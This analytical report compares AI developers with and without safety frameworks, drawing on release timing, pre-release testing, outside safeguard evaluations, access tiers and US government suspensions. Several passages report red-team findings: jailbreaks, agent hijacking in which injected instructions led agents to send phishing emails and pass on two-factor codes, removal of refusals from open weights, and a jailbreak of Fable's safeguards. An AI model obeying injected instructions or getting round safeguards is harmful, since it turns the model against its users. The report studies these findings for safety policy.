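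This is one of the clearest cases of test results keeping a model from the public. Anthropic attributes its decision largely to the model's hacking ability, which included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But it adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its safety framework. If that is right, the delay is evidence that evaluations can change a release, but weak evidence that frameworks do. In a comparison of adopters and non-adopters, the whole delay would still be counted as an effect of the framework. The framework may have helped indirectly, by giving Anthropic the staff and habits to run such tests.

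Further evidence suggests that a shortage of computing power held Mythos back. Before the model came out, Anthropic accidentally published a draft blog post that called it "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient" before any general release, The Information reported. The draft is useful because Anthropic didn't write it to answer critics. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by May sceptics were openly asking whether the company lacked the capacity to meet demand, while Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety.

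### When a gate adds no days

Both explanations of the Mythos delay can be true at once, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters. Let T be the day on which a developer completes its tests and the safeguards they call for. Let C be the day on which it has enough computing power, and P the day on which the product is otherwise ready. If the developer launches as soon as all three conditions hold, the launch day is the latest of the three, and

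$$\text{days added by the gate} = \max\big(0,\; T - \max(C, P)\big)$$

Take the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and suppose that the safeguards were ready on day 63. If computing power and everything else had been ready by day 20, the gate added 43 days. If computing power had taken until day 60, the gate added three. Anthropic could truthfully say in either case that it launched when the safeguards were ready. (The values of T, C and P are invented, as Anthropic has published none of them.)

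The formula assumes that the three dates don't affect one another, which is doubtful. A company that expects its safeguards to take until June has little reason to pay for extra capacity in April. In that case C is late partly because T is late, and the formula attributes too little of the delay to the gate.

A strict gate may not delay a launch, because developers can run tests while they are still training the model, so that T comes before P. Anthropic ran automated tests for chemical and biological risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview. Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants take longer, so it ran those on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to check that the final model had similar abilities. A trial that lasts for weeks may therefore add nothing to the wait, even if a bad result would have stopped the release.

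Safeguards can also be ready in advance. Anthropic released the restricted and public forms of its next version together on 1 September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the spring, the two forms had come out 63 days apart. Anthropic had already built and deployed safeguards of this kind for Fable 5, so the simultaneous release does not show that it had dropped the gate.

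A shortage of computing power may not delay a model's launch. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a much larger successor to K2, in July 2026 and then stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If a similar shortage did hold Mythos back, it lengthened Anthropic's wait but didn't change Moonshot's launch date. Kimi K3 also has two possible release dates, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights up to eleven days after it unveiled the model. The later date matters more for questions about risk, because Moonshot can't undo the release of the weights.

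Governments can also affect when models are available. The Future of Life Institute reported that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its release. Restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A data set should therefore record the first public release and any later interruption separately. Otherwise, an analyst may mistake weeks of government restriction for an effect of a company's framework.

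### Reports of shorter testing

Testing time and the wait before a model's release are separate quantities, although people often treat them as the same. The Financial Times reported on OpenAI's testing in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups recently got just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of the people involved also described the work as less thorough.

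These accounts are anonymous and may not measure the same thing. The six months reported for GPT-4 covers a whole testing period, whereas the few days reported for o3 may be only the time that particular testers had with a late version. Automated testing could also have replaced some slow manual work, though that wouldn't address the complaint about thoroughness.

The sources said OpenAI made the change to release models faster and keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. Cutting the tests only brings a launch forward if the tests were holding it up, which means that T came after C and P. If the sources are right, testing did affect OpenAI's launch dates, and the company shortened it in response to competition.

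OpenAI reportedly spent months testing GPT-4, which it released before it had a framework, but only days testing o3, which it released after adopting one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frameworks lengthen testing. A more plausible explanation than the framework itself is that competition grew much fiercer between the two releases and outweighed any effect the framework had.

Later evidence is patchy, and none of it repeats the measurement. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview governed internal use, not public release. The company later concluded that the review hadn't tested the model enough on long autonomous tasks, partly because the one-day limit encouraged staff to focus on the most obvious failures. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave its outside reviewers a draft paper, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session, but it didn't say how many days they had.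 In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, "rather than after". If some of OpenAI's testing does start only after wide internal use, measuring the wait from first internal use would at least include that testing.

### Releases with known dates

The table below covers the releases discussed above. "Unknown" marks a date that hasn't been established, so the analyst can't calculate that release's wait.

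| Release | Framework at launch? | Training finished | First internal use | Public release | Announced delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August 2025 | About three weeks for safety tests, after an earlier delay for another reason |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | No | Unknown | Unknown | 11 July 2025 | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Yes | Unknown | 24 February 2026 | Never (selected partners from 7 April 2026) | No date set for general release |
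| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | 9 June 2026, suspended within days | None known |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No | Unknown | Unknown | 16 or 17 July 2026, with weights planned by 27 July | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | 1 September 2026 | None known |

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives a date for Kimi K3 one day earlier than Scientific American's. The difference hardly matters beside the other gaps. The only model with a known starting date was never released to the public, so none of the six rows has both a starting date and a public release date.

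In a larger data set, averaging only the released models would leave out cases like Mythos Preview, in which a gate may have had its greatest effect. Suppose an adopter has five models, four of which were released after 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, while the fifth never came out. The average wait for the four released models is 35 days. An analyst can include the fifth by treating its wait as the longest and taking the median, or middle value, of all five, which is 40 days. This works as long as fewer than half the models stay unreleased. However, the company may have kept some of those models internal because a better model replaced them, not because they failed a test.

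Researchers can't make this correction for models that a company abandons without mentioning them. Outsiders know about Mythos Preview because Anthropic published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available, which it had never done before. If Anthropic had not disclosed the model, Fable 5 would have looked like an ordinary launch with no delay.

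## Comparing tests and safeguards before release

Developers publish few dates, but many of them publish long accounts of how they tested a model, which makes testing easier to compare than timing. For each release, an analyst can record:

- which dangerous capability evaluations the developer reported, in each area of risk
- whether it tied a decision to the results
- who outside the company tested the model before release, and with what access
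- how well the safeguards held up when outsiders tested the released model

The developer is the main source for everything on this list except the strength of the safeguards, which outsiders can measure. The analyst also needs a separate code for missing information, because entering zero both when a company didn't run a test and when it hasn't mentioned one overstates what is known.

### What nine developers reported

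The grading sheets behind the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index are a good ready-made data set. They summarise the public documents for one leading model from each of nine companies, in five areas of risk. The table condenses these summaries, using "Tests only" where the developer reported tests but no decision or risk level under its framework.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
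|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong safeguards required | Tests only | Below threshold | Risk "very low" | Tests only |
| GPT-5.5 | High | High | Below High | Tests only | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below threshold | Alert threshold reached, danger level not | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High, moderate with safeguards | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Rated with AI research | Not mentioned |
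| Grok 4.1 | Tests only | Tests only | Not mentioned | Tests only | Tested with misalignment |
| DeepSeek V4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | Capability score only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
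| Mistral Large 3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The five adopters reported tests in 22 of their 25 cells. None of the four non-adopters' 20 cells describes a test that the developer presented as a check for danger.

A "yes" can cover very different amounts of work. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Opus 4.7, and also tested versions of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. For cyberattacks, xAI reported Grok 4.1's scores on two benchmarks and compared them with other models' scores.

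Danger tests and ordinary benchmarks also overlap more than the table shows. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The Future of Life Institute didn't count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of skill. Anthropic also ran CyberGym on Opus 4.7 and listed it among its cyber risk evaluations. Both tests should count in a comparison of what developers knew about their models, but only Anthropic's is relevant to gating, because only Anthropic treated the result as information about risk.

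Decisions vary even among developers with safety frameworks. Anthropic couldn't be confident that Opus 4.7 was below its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, so it required at least the ASL-3 level of protection in its framework. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" for both biology and cyberattacks. xAI had a framework by the time it released Grok 4.1 and ran tests, but it assigned the model no risk tier, and the model card doesn't indicate which scores would have changed the release.

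The two groups do not differ on two of the index's other measures. None of the nine companies mentioned commissioning independent experts to check its own safety evaluations of these models. None reported a new human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that tests whether people with the model get further on a dangerous task than people without it. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6, and an earlier trial by an outside laboratory had included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adopters therefore do more uplift testing overall, but a comparison of only the nine current models would miss this.

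The groups also differ in outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 for hacking ability and misalignment. OpenAI gave early and near-final versions of GPT-5.5 to several organizations, including SecureBio, UK AISI and its American counterpart. Google named three outside testers, Meta named eight, and xAI named none for Grok 4.1.

Even where outsiders took part in testing, their access and independence were limited. According to the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, no tester had continuous access to OpenAI's or Google's models for more than three weeks. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system card about the testers' findings. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 ended after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely, whereas Meta's outside tests ended before wide internal use.

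The index found no public mention of outside testing before release for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai is the only one of the four non-adopters with a definite "no", because it answered the survey and said it had commissioned no such testing.

### Muse Spark's "high" rating

Meta's Muse Spark is a clear example of a test result linked to a release condition. Meta tested the model's knowledge of science with both peaceful and harmful uses, its ability to troubleshoot failed laboratory work and its ability to carry out scientific tasks as an agent. The scores were high enough that Meta couldn't rule out that the model could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards, so it rated the model "high" risk. Meta then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", which met its threshold for deployment.

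Meta rated the same model only "moderate" for cyberattacks. Comparing the two areas comes close to showing how Meta would have acted on a different score, since little else differs between them. If the ratings changed what Meta did, Muse Spark should resist dangerous biology requests more firmly than dangerous hacking requests. The difference should also be larger than in models whose developers rated the two areas alike, since a company might guard biology more closely regardless of its test results.

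The index can't settle this, because it has no safety benchmark scores for Muse Spark. Meta had Scale AI test how well the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI test how well it resisted attempts to get round its safeguards. But Meta itself set the threshold, rated the model, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It may also have planned the same safeguards before it saw any scores, in which case formally tying them to the results only ratified that plan.

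### What "not mentioned" can mean

The blank cells for non-adopters could mean that these companies ran no tests, or that they ran tests but did not disclose them. DeepSeek's R1 shows how a lack of disclosure at launch can mislead.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper on it in *Nature* that September. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. The company added details about R1's safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. An analyst who had classified R1 from its launch documents would have had to revise the entry eight months later.

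*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a substantial safety report, which describes a filter on DeepSeek's own service that checks each user's message against a list of risky keywords. If a message matches, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the exchange against eleven safety standards, and the system decides whether to withdraw the answer. The report also covers six public safety benchmarks, the company's own test sets, performance in several languages, and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

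DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models on most of the public benchmarks but clearly worse on HarmBench. The company attributed much of that weakness to copyright. For example, R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request, which HarmBench counts as unsafe.

But the report doesn't show that DeepSeek did all this before launch. For four of the six public benchmarks, the company took its figures from a Stanford website in April 2025, three months after R1 came out. It may have run its in-house tests earlier. The public benchmarks measure how a model responds to harmful or biased prompts, not how dangerous its capabilities are, so these results wouldn't fill the blank cells in the table above.

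Tests by Chinese industry bodies create a different problem, because some results are public but nobody can match them to a model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of tests from July 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the research institute behind the shared safety pledge. CAICT rated two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai:

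| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT anonymised most of its results, so outsiders don't know which company made the two high-risk models. It also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content far more often when testers tried to elicit it. Models from three non-adopters have therefore been through safety tests that a search of their model cards would miss. But CAICT didn't develop these models, and its ratings don't show that any company changed a release because of them.

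How much an analyst should read into silence depends on how often a company reports the tests it runs. Let t be the share of a group's releases that the developer tested, and r the chance that it reports a test it has run. If nobody reports a test that didn't happen, then

$$P(\text{tested} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{t(1-r)}{1-tr}$$

The numerator is the share of releases that were tested but have no report, and the denominator is the share that have no report, whether or not they were tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-adopters test 60% of their releases. If they report 80% of their tests, a release with no report has a 23% chance of having been tested, so the missing report is strong evidence that it wasn't. If they report only 10%, the chance is 57%, so the missing report is almost no evidence.

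Differences in disclosure can exaggerate the gap in testing between developers that have adopted safety frameworks and those that haven't. Suppose adopters test every release and report 95% of those tests, while non-adopters test 60% of releases and report 10% of those tests. Public documents would then show tests for 95% of adopters' releases and 6% of non-adopters', an apparent gap of 89 percentage points when the true gap is 40.

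Scores based on disclosure almost certainly favour adopters, because an adopter is by definition a company that has published a document about safety testing, and companies that publish one such document are likely to publish others. California's law adds to this by also requiring large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. The index's survey widens the difference, since four of the five adopters answered it and only one of the four non-adopters did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It also acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

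Still, the blank cells probably reflect some real absence of testing. Chinese developers have to pass a security assessment, so they presumably test for prohibited content. But according to an interview with the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI, China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Non-adopters also publish plenty of capability scores, so general secrecy can't explain the blanks. Most likely, they test what their models refuse to say and do much less testing for risks involving biological weapons or sabotage. An analyst should code these cells as "unknown" and report the size of the gap twice, once assuming all of the unknown tests were run and once assuming none were.

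### What independent tests found

Outsiders can ask every released model the same questions, whatever its developer has disclosed. This makes independent tests better evidence about safeguards than model cards, although the test results can't show what a company tested before launch.

One of the most cited comparisons comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own.

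With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker slips instructions into a task to turn an AI agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

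These are large differences, but the test wasn't entirely neutral. CAISI did the work under an American government plan to assess Chinese AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI was independent of the companies but not of the rivalry between the two countries, and outsiders can't rerun its private benchmarks. Ticong adds that CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the vendors' services. This left out DeepSeek's keyword filter and the second model that reviews answers. The test is fair for what someone gets by downloading R1, but probably too harsh on DeepSeek's own app.

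Other researchers found the same weakness. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's language models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaking. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request but that its safeguards failed almost completely under adversarial testing.

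It is less clear that frameworks explain the difference. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, which fits the idea that developers with frameworks build stronger safeguards. But the paper also cites the same researchers' earlier results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which gave 59 and 79 unsafe responses before any manual check. Both counts were lower than R1's. GPT-4 therefore did better than R1 even though both were launched by developers without a framework at the time. GPT-4o, launched after OpenAI adopted its framework, did slightly worse than GPT-4. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4 by the time of the test, so these results only hint that experience or budget matters more than a framework.

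A newer government test gives better evidence that non-adopters differ from one another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with recent Claude models, GPT-5.5 and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

CAISI wrote 30 cyberattack requests with a plainly malicious purpose and tried them on each model with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it held out longer against tailored attacks than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American models. But when CAISI asked it to develop exploits step by step in ten tasks, without giving an openly malicious reason, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the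 American ones.

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all lack safety frameworks, so a framework can't explain why Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better than the other two companies' models. If non-adopters differ this much from one another, the average gap between adopters and non-adopters may depend heavily on which non-adopters the analyst includes.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter and the Chinese models as weights with no added filters. This matches how people would run each, but it means that part of the gap between the two groups' results comes from publishing weights at all. CAISI also warns that its results set only a minimum for how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since users can remove the model's refusals.

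Outside tests can also fill in missing information about capabilities. In July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. This test shouldn't count as a comparison of safeguards, though, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level protections to measure those models' full ability.

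The benchmark scores that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026 cover more developers. The version of HarmBench used here measures resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests in 314 categories of risk. The virology column uses expert questions that a model should refuse. The index describes this column as a refusal rate but counts lower scores as better, so the figures must show the share of questions that the model answered.

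| Model tested | Framework? | HarmBench (higher is safer) | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | Hazardous virology questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.93 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.77 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.68 | 0.78 | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | No | 0.80 | 0.94 | 98% |
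| Qwen 3.6 Max preview | No | 0.99 | 0.86 | 99.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | No | 0.47 | 0.40 | 100% |

On HarmBench adopters average 0.93 and non-adopters 0.74, but Qwen ties for the best score. On AIR-Bench the averages are 0.83 and 0.75, but without Mistral the non-adopters average 0.86, slightly above the adopters. (Gemini's 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores it summarises, so it may be a misprint. A score of 0.83 would raise the adopters' average only to 0.85.) Chinese law requires models to refuse certain requests, which may help explain GLM's high score. GLM also has by far the lowest score on XSTest, a benchmark that penalises models for refusing harmless questions, so some of its refusals may be indiscriminate.

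The virology results bear most directly on severe risks. The non-adopters and Gemini answered nearly all of the questions, while Opus 4.7 answered fewer than half. Google had rated Gemini below its threshold for biological risk, so it presumably had little reason under its framework to add strong safeguards there, whereas Anthropic had decided that Opus needed them. Gating would produce this difference between Gemini and Opus. The other two adopters fit less well. GPT-5.5 answered 84% despite its "High" rating, and Grok 4.3 answered about as few as Opus, although xAI had given Grok 4.1 no rating. The index tested later versions of Grok, GLM and Qwen than those in the grading sheets, so an analyst can match the scores with the reported tests by developer but not always by release.

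Of the models in this table, only those from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have public weights, so the comparison mixes the effects of frameworks and open release. Testing open-weight models from both groups, all without added filters, would better separate these effects. CAISI tested open-weight models from both groups in 2025, including gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models, but the 8% figure in NIST's summary combines the American models and doesn't give a separate result for gpt-oss.

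## Comparing who is given access

Publishing a model's weights gives the public more access than any other kind of release. Developers that keep their weights private have narrower options, and an analyst can rank them all on one scale:

| Level | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's own staff | Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 |
| 1 | Partners the developer has vetted | Claude Mythos 5 |
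| 2 | Anyone with an account, behind the developer's safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 3 | Anyone who downloads the weights | GLM-5.3 |

The numbers only put the levels in order. The step from level 2 to level 3 is bigger than the others because the developer can't reverse it. Counting how many of each group's releases reach each level therefore makes more sense than averaging the levels.

The same model can also have different levels of access for different uses. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to let selected researchers use the model without its biology safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. An analyst should therefore pick one capability and ask who can use it. The comparison below uses hacking.

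### Why open weights have no tiers

Access tiers only work if the developer runs the model on its own servers. There it can check who a customer is, pass a suspicious request to a weaker model, look for patterns across conversations and close an account. An open-weight model runs on the user's computers, where the developer can do none of this.

A model's training to refuse comes with the weights, but users can undo it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By the end of that month, a startup called Abliteration had launched its own version without many of the usual safeguards, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

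The developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them either. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off Fable 5 for every user on the day it received a government order. If Z.ai received such an order for GLM-5.3, it could stop offering the model, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

### Four models with similar hacking scores

Within six weeks in mid-2026, three developers released models with similar scores on a hacking test but on very different terms. The scores appear together in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). (SpaceXAI is a newer trading name of xAI.)

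| Model | CyberGym score | Who could use its hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Vetted partners from 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | About 20 partners from 26 June, everyone from 9 July, with safeguards |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | Everyone from 8 July, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | Everyone from 28 May, with safeguards |

CyberGym gives an AI agent known vulnerabilities in real software. The agent has to reproduce the crashes they cause and build working exploits. The score is the average share it reproduces.

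xAI measured Grok 4.5 itself and copied the other scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, whose tests may have used different tools and time limits. It also ran Grok at a "high" reasoning setting, while the scores for Sol and Opus 4.8 come from a "max" setting. Given these differences, a gap of two or three points means little.

A refusal can also look like a lack of ability. In the first version of the card, dated 14 July, SpaceXAI scored Opus 4.8 at 0.0%, with a footnote explaining that Anthropic's models had refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. Six days later it replaced the zero with Anthropic's own figure, 78.1%. Where figures were available, the corrected scores are for models without their normal safeguards, so they measure what a model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

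Two models with similar scores on known vulnerabilities can also differ in how dangerous they are. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that when the company tested Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major browsers, and it describes Mythos 5 as at least comparable. The two companies' tests differed, but Mythos 5 may well be more capable than Sol in ways that a 0.2-point gap in scores doesn't reveal.

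Based on the scores, Grok 4.5's closest match is therefore Opus 4.8 rather than Mythos 5. Elon Musk also called Grok "an Opus-class model" at its launch. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to everyone at once, and said in its announcement that models at the level of Mythos Preview needed stronger cyber safeguards before a general release. If Anthropic had built Grok 4.5, the company might have released that model to everyone too.

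### The terms each developer set

Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing its strongest hacking models with defenders. By early June the programme covered roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Everyone else got Fable 5, the same model with safeguards that pass flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Members of the public who asked an Anthropic model for help with hacking were therefore using Opus 4.8 both before and after the launch.

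Anthropic's stated reason was that Mythos-class models could give attackers serious help that they couldn't get elsewhere. It wanted to release Fable quickly and accepted that its safeguards would block some harmless requests. Bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

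Fable's classifiers also look for distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train its own. Anthropic argued that others could release the resulting models without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business. An analyst who counted every restriction as purely a safety measure would miss this commercial purpose.

OpenAI offered Sol to about 20 partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. Its safeguards included classifiers that check answers as the model writes them, and reviews of a user's wider activity. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute still found some universal jailbreaks "within hours" during testing before deployment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI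 said it fixed them before the public release.

xAI had no vetted tier for Grok 4.5. Musk had announced in late June that the model was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* (2026) reports. On 8 July, xAI released it through its API, its coding tool Grok Build and Cursor, a coding product whose maker it had bought. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) adds that the model wasn't yet available in the European Union. xAI also left it out of its consumer apps at first, but anyone outside the EU could sign up for another channel, so the release belongs at level 2.

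### Grok 4.5's model card and the complaint about it

In the card, xAI presented its terms as a principle. It wrote, "We do not restrict use of our model in any legitimate use case", and promised never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This was probably a criticism of Anthropic, although Anthropic tells users when a request falls back to Opus 4.8.

Even with this promise, xAI trained Grok 4.5 to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, and says it may add filters for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. xAI restricts requests by their content and, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't reserve any abilities for approved users, so a professional defender gets the same model as everyone else.

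SpaceXAI reported these results for the safeguards:

| Test | Result for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Prompts it should refuse, with jailbreaks | Complied with 0.73% |
| Harmful requests in six languages, without jailbreaks | Complied with 1.1% |
| Dangerous biology requests | Refused 97.9% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests | Refused 96.7% |
| Harmful or dual-use requests in an internal hacking test | Apparently complied with 7.8% |

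These rates are low, but xAI wrote or assembled most of the tests itself, and an average is a poor guide to how a persistent attacker would fare. If every attempt had an independent 0.73% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would get at least one harmful answer about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that works once will often work again. Anthropic and OpenAI reported searches for universal jailbreaks, which measure something different, so an analyst can't use the three companies' own figures to rank their safeguards.

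xAI didn't explain in the card how any of these results affected the release. It described Grok's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold, and it assigned no risk level for hacking. It also treated the model's score on an honesty test as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

xAI dated the card 14 July, six days after the launch. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework in February, argued that xAI may have violated California's Senate Bill 53 by not publishing the required transparency report alongside the model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions the complaint but no response from xAI, and xAI doesn't seem to have replied in public.

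The report is due when the model comes out, so the complaint looks plausible on timing alone. The late card may not have fully resolved it, because the report must also cover the role of outside testers, and the card names outside organisations only for benchmarks of coding and office work. xAI could have published the missing information elsewhere, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint. For now, an analyst should code the release as "disputed", as with GPT-5.3-Codex.

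### What the US government decided

The government changed the terms of two of these releases, so who could use a model doesn't always show what its developer wanted. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order made this voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026).

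Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. On 12 June, the government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a widely used product. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent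 process set out in law. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Access to Mythos 5 widened more slowly. Quartz reported on 9 July that only a narrow set of American organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its other partners.

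This suspension is a rare case in which a test result clearly changed who could use a model. But outsiders ran the test after the launch, and the government acted on the result, so Anthropic's framework doesn't explain the decision or the 19 days.

OpenAI announced a preview of Sol on 26 June and said it was limiting access at the government's request. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly called Sam Altman to warn against a public release without approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and the administration approved the general release in time for 9 July.

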